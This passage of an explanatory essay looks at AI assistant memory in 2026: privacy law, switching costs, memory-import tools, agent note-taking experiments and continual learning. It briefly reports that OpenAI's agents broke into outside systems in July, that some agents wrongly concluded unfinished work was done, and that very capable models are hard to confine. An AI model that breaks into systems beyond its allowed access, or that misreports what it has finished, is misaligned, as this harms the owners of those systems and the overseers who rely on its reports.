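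Memory would also make privilege harder to apply. A court can usually tell whether somebody was consulting a lawyer, but a profile written by dreaming may combine a legal worry, a diagnosis and a taste for quiet restaurants in one paragraph. A judge would have to decide which parts are privileged. A narrower law might work better, such as one restricting demands for the chats of people who have nothing to do with a case, whatever the chats are about.

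### What European law requires

The GDPR already gives people in the EU rights matching all four kinds of control. It exempts a diary the runner keeps for herself, but not a company that stores and analyses one for her.

The runner has a right to know what a company holds about her and to receive a copy, normally within a month. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that personal data can include opinions and assessments of a person, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. ChatGPT's inferences about her should therefore count as personal data, along with her own words, and a summary page that omits some of them would probably not satisfy a request.

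The law also limits what a company may store. OpenAI needs a legal basis for the profile, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and usually require explicit consent for a service like this. In 2022 the same court ruled that these rules can also cover information that reveals such facts indirectly. A note that the runner has stopped training and is comparing knee supports might qualify.

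It is debatable whether she has given explicit consent. OpenAI could argue that she volunteered the information to a product that openly has a memory, which she could have turned off. A critic could reply that explicit consent requires a clear statement agreeing to this particular use, and that asking about a sore knee isn't one. The finding that ChatGPT created 96 per cent of saved memories unprompted supports the critic, although some of those users may have agreed to memory in general.

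Two other principles conflict more directly with remembering "every detail". A company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. An assistant that stores everything in case it proves useful would be hard to justify under these rules. OpenAI's best answer would be that remembering everything is the purpose, because the user asked for it. That answer would be stronger for users who chose a lifelong archive than for those who never opened the settings.

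The data must also be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and people can demand corrections. An outdated memory can therefore be a legal problem as well as a technical one. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs for legal claims, so European law would not have prevented every preservation order. But European law probably helps explain why the October 2025 agreement excluded European data.

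Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. No European regulator seems to have brought a public case about ChatGPT's memory in 2026, so the question of consent remains open. The runner's friend, who told her he planned to leave his job, also has rights over what OpenAI stores about him, but he is unlikely to use them because he doesn't know she mentioned his plan to ChatGPT.

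## Memory as a reason to stay with one company

If memory made ChatGPT hard to leave, it would be worth a lot of money to OpenAI. The commercial argument is that AI models are becoming alike, so no company can keep its customers just by having the best one. But an assistant that remembers its customers becomes more useful the longer they use it, the argument goes, and they stay because they can't take that memory to a competitor.

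Altman made much of this argument in the December interview. He compared loyalty to ChatGPT with loyalty to a toothpaste, which most people pick once and then keep buying. He also told Kantrowitz that the main thing consumers wanted was "not more IQ", and that he expected businesses that connect their data to OpenAI to be "pretty sticky too". Kantrowitz, not Altman, concluded that memory could make ChatGPT very hard to leave.

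The comparison to toothpaste is odd because toothpaste stores no information about the people who use it. People keep buying the same brand out of habit, and habit could keep them using ChatGPT even if it had no memory. Their loyalty is therefore weak evidence that memory makes them stay.

### What leaving would cost

Economists call what a customer loses by moving to a competitor a switching cost. Suppose ChatGPT's memory is worth $6 a month to the marathon runner, and a rival would need six months of steady learning to know her as well. She starts $6 a month worse off, and the gap shrinks to nothing over the six months, so the total cost is

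$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \$6 \times 6 = \$18$$

If the rival's other advantages are worth $2 a month to her, she needs nine months to come out ahead. She might reasonably decide not to switch, especially if she expects ChatGPT to catch up before then.

The $18 also gives OpenAI some room to raise its price. If the rival is only as good as ChatGPT and she looks a year ahead, OpenAI could charge her $1.50 a month more before leaving became worthwhile. Ten million subscribers like her would bring in an extra $180 million a year. Free users might put up with more advertising instead.

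Now suppose she can take some of the memory with her. If $m$ is its monthly value, $T$ the number of months needed to rebuild it and $s$ the share that moves, the cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, T\, (1 - s)^2$$

Moving half the memory halves both the initial gap and the time needed to close it, so the cost falls by three-quarters, to $4.50. She comes out ahead after two months. Even a fairly poor import tool can therefore greatly weaken the commercial argument. The real saving is probably smaller, though, because the facts that are easiest to move are also those a new assistant would learn fastest.

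*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that leaving a company becomes psychologically harder when its record of a user includes intimate disclosures, and that this helps leading companies keep their share of the market. The paper predicts a weaker effect where people can take their history with them. These claims are theoretical and still need testing.

### Are the assistants alike, and does knowing the user help?

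The assistants seem to be close substitutes for everyday use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from technology-focused online communities in late 2025 and found no significant difference in satisfaction between users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The groups were small, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 60 per cent of AI users used ChatGPT for shopping and 57 per cent used Gemini.

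Programming is an exception. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent of them, but the first choice for 33 per cent of those who used AI for coding, compared with 39 per cent for ChatGPT. A programmer who sees a real difference in quality has a reason to switch, and memory may not outweigh it.

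There is less evidence that an assistant improves as it learns about its user. In the small MemUse trial, better recall did not make users more satisfied. Still, some people value being known. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for hobbies because it knew about their passion for birds and teaching another model would take too much effort. One sentence could tell another model about that passion, but could not convey a year of conversations about birds.

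### Moving memories to a rival

In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic tells people in this position, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work." Its import feature, as Willison (2026) pointed out in March, "is a prompt". The user gives ChatGPT a paragraph of instructions to list everything it remembers about them, with dates and in their own words where possible. They then paste the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memories.

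Google followed on 26 March 2026 with a similar tool for Gemini. The tool also lets people upload their full chat history, which they can then search and continue (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), Meta accepts chat files too.

| Moving to | What moves | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | A list of memories, as text | No full chats; Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work |
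| Gemini | A summary of memories, and full chats in ZIP files of up to 5 GB | Personal accounts of adults only; not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch |
| ChatGPT | A memory file that the user prepares and uploads; work settings and reusable instructions, through the desktop app | No full chats |

The ChatGPT row comes from *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a guide in a Taiwanese business magazine. The guide lists six steps for moving from Claude to ChatGPT, including work settings, and two for moving memories from ChatGPT to Claude. OpenAI's help page on memory describes no import from competitors. Commercial incentives could explain the difference, because OpenAI, as the market leader, has the most customers to lose if switching becomes easy.

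If the runner moved to Claude, ChatGPT's list would probably include the marathon and her goal, but it might leave out her doctor's warning, since the list contains only what the model selects. Anthropic's prompt has the user ask the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, which a model can't reliably do. Claude might then discard her knee trouble as irrelevant to work. In *Import and export your memory from Claude*, Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that it may not always succeed.

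If she moves her full history to Gemini, the doctor's warning moves too, but Gemini still has to retrieve it when it is relevant. She also accepts new terms. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the company uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models on them.

Pasting a list of memories into a new assistant can also transfer mistakes. If ChatGPT has wrongly stored that she has a 12-year-old child, the new assistant receives this as a fact, without the conversation that would expose the error.

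A full export may also contain more than she wants to give another company. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, built a free tool called Selective Memory to address this. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it uses keywords and patterns to flag chats about subjects such as health, money and location, so that the user can remove or edit them before uploading the file. It runs on the user's computer but requires the programming language Python, which will put most people off.

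The runner doesn't need to move her emails or medical records, because she can connect them to any assistant that supports them. A business can do the same with its documents. Altman's "pretty sticky" customers may stay more because of the work they put into setting up permissions and automated tasks than because OpenAI has memories a competitor couldn't obtain.

All of this is possible because today's assistants store their memories as text. Memory trained into a model's weights would be much harder to move, since an addition trained for one model generally won't work in another. Altman's trillion-token context window would keep the record of a user's life as text, the easiest form to move to a competitor.

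### The European right to data portability

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to data portability. The runner can ask OpenAI for the personal data she has provided, in a structured, machine-readable format, and pass it to a competitor. She can also ask OpenAI to send it directly to the competitor where technically feasible. The right applies only where a company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. If OpenAI based its profiles on a legitimate interest instead, the right wouldn't cover them.

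The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that data she "provided" includes her own words and what a service observed about her, but not what it inferred or generated. Her question about knee supports therefore counts, as does a log of when she asked it, but a conclusion that she has probably given up the marathon does not. The status of a note that merely repeats what she said is less clear, though she would have a good case for including it.

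She can get the inferences through her right of access, but that right doesn't oblige OpenAI to send anything to a competitor, so she would have to pass them on herself.

Companies seldom transfer data directly, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a non-profit that promotes such transfers. DTI doubts that technical difficulty is what prevents them. It also reports that campaigners have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms and requires continuous, real-time access to portable data. Such access would let the runner keep two assistants equally well informed, without relying on exports that are out of date within a month.

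Google's chat import tool was not available in the EU at launch, so users there, who have the strongest right to take their chats elsewhere, couldn't use it to move them to Gemini. Google later announced the tool for the UK in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* goes further than portability and proposes a memory that the user controls and shares selectively with different assistants. That would remove most of the difficulty of switching. It would also let a thief find everything in one place, and the companies with the most users would have little commercial reason to support it.

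### Whether people stay

Surveys and app data give very different answers about how many people use more than one assistant, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | What counts as using more than one | Share of users, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Apptopia, US, second quarter of 2026 | Opening each phone app at least five times in a month | 14 |
| Zou, US, June 2026 | Having different main assistants for different tasks | 43 |
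| Awan and colleagues, technology communities, late 2025 | Using at least two in the past six months | 82 |

Many people have tried a second assistant, but far fewer rely on one. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) gives the lowest figure for people using more than one assistant. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out people who use one assistant on their phone and another on a work computer.

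Apptopia also compared people's use in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second chatbot. In three of the four pairings it examined, people kept using the new app but spent more time with the old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT. There was no comparison group, so these changes could have other causes, such as a busy month at work. Still, they are some evidence that people often add an assistant instead of replacing one, and so avoid the drawbacks of switching.

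ChatGPT had a memory, but its share of app use still fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year later, according to Apptopia figures reported by Fortune (2026). Gemini's share rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent over the same period. ChatGPT's share could have fallen this far without it losing any users, if the market had grown by 53 per cent and every newcomer had chosen a competitor.

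The import tools made no obvious difference to this trend. eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* cites another company's estimates, which show ChatGPT's share falling steadily from September 2025. It first fell below 50 per cent in March 2026, when Google launched its tool, and reached 46.4 per cent in May. Apptopia recorded a small rise in ChatGPT's American share in June, its first in eleven months. Neither Google nor Anthropic seems to have published how many people have imported their memories.

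The American Bazaar reports a surge in people uninstalling ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense. Any memories ChatGPT had of them didn't stop them, but uninstalling the app doesn't delete the account or its memories, so both are still there if they return.

There is also evidence of loyalty. eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that in spring 2026 ChatGPT had the lowest churn, the proportion of users who stop using an app, at 25 per cent. Claude and Grok were next, at 36 per cent. Memory may have contributed, but ChatGPT is also the assistant that most people tried first. Awan and colleagues found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had switched to it from a competitor. That looks more like ordinary brand loyalty than an effect of memory.

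Nearly all these figures predate the much better memory that OpenAI released in June 2026, so they show that the older system didn't lock people in. The new one could have a stronger effect.

### When staying is a good choice

People may also stay because memory is useful to them. The $6 a month in the example is a benefit to the runner, and she loses nothing by staying if no competitor suits her better. One way to tell a satisfied customer from a trapped one is to ask whether she would stay if everything ChatGPT knew could move with her without expense or effort. Staying becomes a problem when she would rather leave, or when OpenAI raises its price because it knows she won't leave.

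Competition for new customers limits the harm, because someone with no history loses nothing by choosing another company. OpenAI has to offer newcomers good terms before it can profit from their loyalty, and its free version is partly such an offer. But as more people build up long histories with one assistant, companies have fewer newcomers to compete for.

Competitors can also win users with features unrelated to memory. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, and $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers. Zou didn't estimate the value of memory. If it were worth the $6 in the example, a competitor that kept human reviewers out would be the better choice for the average user from the first day, unless ChatGPT made the same promise. However, people may choose differently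 when they spend their own money.

### Google, Apple and Microsoft's head start

The runner may have used Gmail for ten years before she first opened ChatGPT. Her account could contain her lease, her race entries and every appointment with her physiotherapist. With her permission, Google's Gemini can use all of this and her search history, so on the first day it may have more information about some parts of her life than ChatGPT gathered in a year. Microsoft has a similar advantage with people who use Outlook and its office software, and Apple with those who keep their messages and photos on an iPhone.

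ChatGPT can connect to many of the same services, which narrows the gap. But OpenAI then depends on competitors, who could restrict its access or give their own assistants a smoother connection.

Holding users' data has not been enough to win them, though. Microsoft stores a huge amount of office work, yet Copilot was the main assistant for only 4 per cent of the people Zou surveyed, and 72 per cent of its paying users had a subscription from an employer or school. Gemini's users reported the lowest switching costs of any major assistant's, despite all the data Google holds on them. Gemini may owe more of its growth to being built into products people already use.

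OpenAI's own advantage is that people tell a chatbot things they would not put in an email. Gmail has the receipt for the runner's marathon entry, but not the conversation in which she asked ChatGPT whether she should pull out.

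## Is memory the next leap?

IBTimes UK combined three separate claims when it reported that AI's next giant jump would come from memory and not from smarter thinking. Better memory could make assistants more useful to ordinary customers. It could let AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, work for longer without losing track of the task. Or it could be a missing part of general intelligence, something AI must have before it can do most of what people do. That would be a far bigger discovery than a way to make assistants more useful.

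"Memory" also means different things in different claims. Suppose the marathon runner is organising a charity race and asks an agent to find sponsors.

- Remembering the user means knowing that she has a bad knee and likes short emails.
- Remembering the task means knowing that the agent has written to 40 local firms, that six have replied, and that the bakery wants to hear back after Easter.
- Learning a skill means writing a better letter to the hundredth firm than to the first, because the agent has noticed what works.

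These abilities don't depend on one another. A spreadsheet could record everything about the progress of the sponsor hunt without being able to learn how to write a letter. Skill at writing the letters is the hardest to store, because even a person who had written all hundred might be unable to explain why the later ones were better.

### Do people use an assistant more if it remembers them?

Altman came closest in December to ranking reasoning below anything else when he said that consumers did not chiefly want "more IQ". But he told Kantrowitz that businesses still did, and he didn't mention memory in his remark about consumers.

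OpenAI described memory in June 2026 as "a critical part of the ChatGPT experience". Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from more than 900 million in February that year to about 1.2 billion in December. Paying subscribers rose from more than 50 million to more than 100 million, although only the later figure includes business plans.

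OpenAI released its new memory system between those dates, but it also released several new models and dozens of other features, so the totals can't show what memory contributed. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparison between subscribers who got the new system early and those who had to wait.

More direct evidence is mixed. Most users of the health feature let ChatGPT use their records without asking each time, which suggests they liked not having to repeat themselves. But in the MemUse trial, better recall did not raise satisfaction.

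OpenAI's release notes hint at its priorities. From 22 September to 30 October 2026, OpenAI listed about 40 changes to ChatGPT. Some gave it new material to draw on, such as iCloud mail, but none improved its memory. The change that reached the most people was a smarter model, GPT-6, which went to free users from 8 October and can answer with diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements.

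### Dots

OpenAI's most ambitious attempt to make ChatGPT remember tasks is the dot, an always-on agent that it launched on 29 September 2026. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. The dot keeps working between conversations and comes back with results or questions. According to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026), each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, can reach more than 4,000 apps and has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time.

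A dot remembers the preferences it learns from its owner's feedback, and it keeps the context of a project when the conversation moves elsewhere. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that the same dot is available in ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The runner could start her sponsor search in ChatGPT and hand it to her fellow organisers in Slack without briefing the agent again. Since 28 October, some American subscribers have also been able to text their dot, which has the same memory by text as in the app.

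When a dot has no task, it looks through its owner's connected apps for ways to help, but can't send or change anything. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot found the missing bill and prepared an invoice for him to approve.

On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. This takes less memory than it seems to, because the receipt is probably in the owner's email, and the dot needs access to that email and a reason to look.

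Another of OpenAI's examples, watching several websites for a suitable flat, depends more on memory. To be useful after three weeks, a dot needs a record of which flats it has already suggested, and perhaps that its owner turned one down because of the stairs. No email or website contains that information unless somebody wrote it down.

OpenAI does not seem to have measured how much a dot's memory improves its work. Experiments with other agents give some idea.

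### What notes add to long tasks

Everything an agent reads and does adds tokens to its context window, so on a long task the window eventually fills up. The software then replaces the older material with a summary, a step that engineers call compaction, and the agent carries on from there. Each summary can lose something. If a summary keeps a particular detail with a probability of 98 per cent, the chance that the detail survives 20 rounds is

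$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

An agent can avoid this by saving important facts in a file and reading them later. In November 2025 Anthropic's engineers described such a system for building a web application. In the first session, the agent wrote a list of more than 200 features and marked them all as failing. In each later session, it read the list and a progress file, built one feature, tested it and updated both files. Without these records, agents tended to attempt everything at once, and in later sessions they sometimes saw the half-built application and concluded that the job was done.

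Those files made a practical difference, but other tests suggest that notes add less than one might expect. Two months earlier, Anthropic had introduced a memory tool for agents. It reported that the tool, combined with automatic removal of old material from the context window, improved performance on an internal search test by 39 per cent. Removing old material alone improved it by 29 per cent. The notes therefore added about 8 per cent to the performance of an agent that was already removing old material ($1.39 / 1.29 \approx 1.08$).

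Two experiments from early 2026 found that the quality of the notes matters a great deal. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 86 tasks in 11 fields, with and without written instructions for each type of task. Human-written instructions raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, probably because models already know more about programming. When the models wrote their own instructions before starting, the average gain disappeared.

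*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) studied the standing notes that coding agents read before each task in a software project. The notes tended to lower the agents' success rate and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. The agents generally followed the notes, so they ran extra tests and read more files than the task required. The runner's agent could fail in a similar way if its notes included an instruction to check every firm's accounts before writing a two-line email.

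The models in *SkillsBench* had to write instructions before they had tried the task. Notes based on experience are more promising. In Google's *ReasoningBank* (2025), an agent judged its own successes and failures and stored a short lesson from each. These lessons raised its success rate on website tasks by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. That gain is useful, and of these results it comes closest to learning a skill, although the agent kept what it learned as text.

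Poor memory may not be the main reason that agents fail at long jobs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the start-up Andon Labs had models manage a simulated vending machine business in runs that could exceed 20 million tokens. Some models misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. But the breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so the researchers doubted that memory limits had caused them. All these experiments used now-outdated models, and newer ones may write better notes and recover from more of their mistakes.

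### Learning on the job

The strongest claim for memory concerns continual learning, a model's lasting improvement from experience after its training has ended. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for its importance in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay he published in June 2025. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

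Patel argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A new employee may be little use for months and then become indispensable. A model is often more useful than a new employee on the first day, but it is no better six months later. It may adapt well when a user corrects it during a conversation, but it loses most of what it picked up by the next one.

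Patel compared written instructions to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student starts a piece and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying the same piece. No student would learn the instrument this way, however carefully the teacher writes. Patel gave about even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

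His argument depends on how much of a job people can put into words. The sponsor hunt suits notes well, because the results are emails and replies, and a good lesson such as "ask for a specific sum" fits in one sentence. An editor's sense of when a joke goes on too long is much harder to write down, and Patel's experience was with that kind of work, as he had spent about a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his podcast.

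Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the opposing view on Patel's podcast in February 2026, saying that continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier. He thought training on a wide enough range of tasks could give a model much of what an employee learns by practice, and the context window could supply the details specific to one workplace. He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and he regarded longer windows as an engineering problem.

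Suppose a new employee reads, hears and writes about 50,000 tokens in a working day. A window of a million tokens would hold 20 such days, and Fern's 10 million would hold 200, or most of a working year, so an agent could start each morning by rereading everything that had happened since it was hired. But tests of long windows have found that models don't always reason well about all the text in them.

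Frequent retraining is the other substitute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. At that rate, developers can soon fix a mistake that many users run into. But retraining won't teach a new model what the runner's local bakery likes in a letter, because no developer would collect training data on that.

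By late 2026 both sides had better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. The model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so a great deal of learning can evidently take place inside the context window. But a game is much shorter than a job, and what the model learns in one user's game doesn't make it better at the next user's.

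Altman himself named continual learning as a gap, which supports Patel's view. According to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said in July 2026 that it was hard to think of things GPT-5.6 couldn't do. But he said it still fell short of AGI because it couldn't learn continuously in real time or carry out complex physical tasks unaided. He still expected AGI soon.

Five weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). There is no sign that Astra's weights change as people use it, so Brockman must think either that AGI doesn't require continual learning or that the substitutes for it are now good enough.

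Altman's trillion-token ideal of May 2025 is one of the substitutes, because its weights never change. An assistant built that way could remember the runner's whole life without getting better at writing to sponsors, unless it could work out the lesson from the record each time. Designs whose weights change during use, such as Google's Titans and Hope, are a more direct attempt at what Patel described.

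Companies have a safety reason to adopt such designs slowly, even if they work. After its agents broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout a model's training (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). If a model's weights kept changing after release, people would be using a different model from the one the company had tested.

The potential gain also goes well beyond a better assistant. Patel pointed out that copies of a model could pool what they learned. A model with a million copies at work could learn from a million jobs at once, while an employee learns from only one. That would be a leap, but it has little to do with remembering every detail of one user's life.

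### What the largest advances of 2026 relied on

In May 2025, Altman guessed offhand that AI would make or assist large scientific discoveries in 2026. That forecast was far more accurate than the one the press attributed to him in December.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On 6 October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, computers can't efficiently find even good approximate answers unless they can also efficiently solve a whole class of notoriously hard problems. Knowing about a user's diet or marathon doesn't help with a proof, so the kind of memory Altman described in December can't have contributed to these results.

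Remembering the task probably did matter. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and refers back to them, so its context window serves as working memory. A long proof needs a lot of that memory. The headline contrast between memory and reasoning is therefore partly false.

A mathematical error, like a false memory, does more damage once later work builds on it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after publishing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day.

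AI research itself provides the best figures on long tasks. In November OpenAI published a report on how its researchers used agents. As The Rundown AI relates, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October 2026:

| Time a person would need | March, per cent | October, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

The mix of tasks also changed, so the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better models. OpenAI's figures don't isolate any effect of memory.

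They do allow a rough check on whether agents were losing the thread. The tasks in the second row take about twice as long as those in the first. If an agent ran the same risk of failure in every hour's worth of work, doubling the length would square the success rate, which for October gives

$$0.46^2 \approx 0.21$$

An agent whose memory steadily declined as it worked should do worse than that, but OpenAI's agents managed 35 per cent. Either task length was not the main problem, or researchers were more selective about which long tasks they gave the agents.

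People were still directing a good deal of the work. OpenAI's report of 6 September found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. In the November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", though they also credited the coding agent Codex with helping to produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra. A better record of the project might have prevented some of the interventions, but it wouldn't obviously improve an agent's judgement about which experiment is worth running.

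Memory of the workplace may have helped in one area. According to the September report, agents excelled at fixing problems with OpenAI's internal research systems, and one team stopped holding its regular sessions to help researchers with such problems. There is little public text about those systems, so the agents presumably had to learn how they worked from the company's own code and documents. Patel thought a model would struggle to build up this kind of local knowledge, but these agents seem to have coped by looking it up when they needed it.

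Other measures point to reasoning and agents. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

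*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, bears most directly on the headlines. It compared several possible trends with past data on four measures of AI ability. Three showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, and Epoch AI attributed the speedup to reasoning models.

### What Altman named as next

In an interview released on 26 July 2026, Altman divided AI products into three phases. Chatbots such as ChatGPT came first and coding agents such as Codex second. The third phase, which was just beginning, was persistent agents that work independently for long periods, like an employee or colleague, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. OpenAI had dropped its video generator Sora to put more people and computing power into coding agents. Persistent agents need to remember their tasks, so this forecast includes memory, but only as a component.

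Two days later, on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, Altman described the personal assistant he wants. It would listen to his meetings, read his documents and watch his screen all day. It would keep thinking while he slept and have new ideas and a to-do list ready in the morning. A slider would set how much computing it used overnight, and Altman said he would turn it up a long way and pay a lot for the result.

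This is clearly the assistant from the December interview, except that it also comes up with ideas at night. If it only remembered the day, Altman would have a very good record of it but would have to think of the ideas himself.

The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised the conversation, adds that Altman was still testing how comfortable he felt about letting AI see everything on his screen. It also reports that he considers computing power the real limit if everybody wants such an assistant. The scale of the problem is easy to see. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had an assistant that did one dollar's worth of thinking a night, the bill would be

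$$\$1 \times 1.2 \text{ billion} \times 365 = \$438 \text{ billion a year}$$

For comparison, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices.

In the same interview, Altman said that intelligence was becoming a commodity, and he was asked, in effect, what would protect OpenAI from competitors. He listed the scale of its computing, how deeply its products fit into people's work, a familiar brand and falling costs. He did not mention users' memories, although seven months earlier he had strongly emphasized customers who stay.

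By autumn, Altman's subjects had moved further from memory. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) divides an interview of 29 October into eleven chapters, none of them about memory. The topics include security flaws in widely used software, the difficulty of confining very capable models, mathematics, swarms of agents, and computing power, which takes up more than 12 minutes.

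Altman did talk about personal agents, which he expects to replace many web forms and mobile apps. An agent that books the runner's physiotherapy needs her address, the name of her insurer and which knee needs treatment. The task requires a few dozen correct facts and permission to use them.
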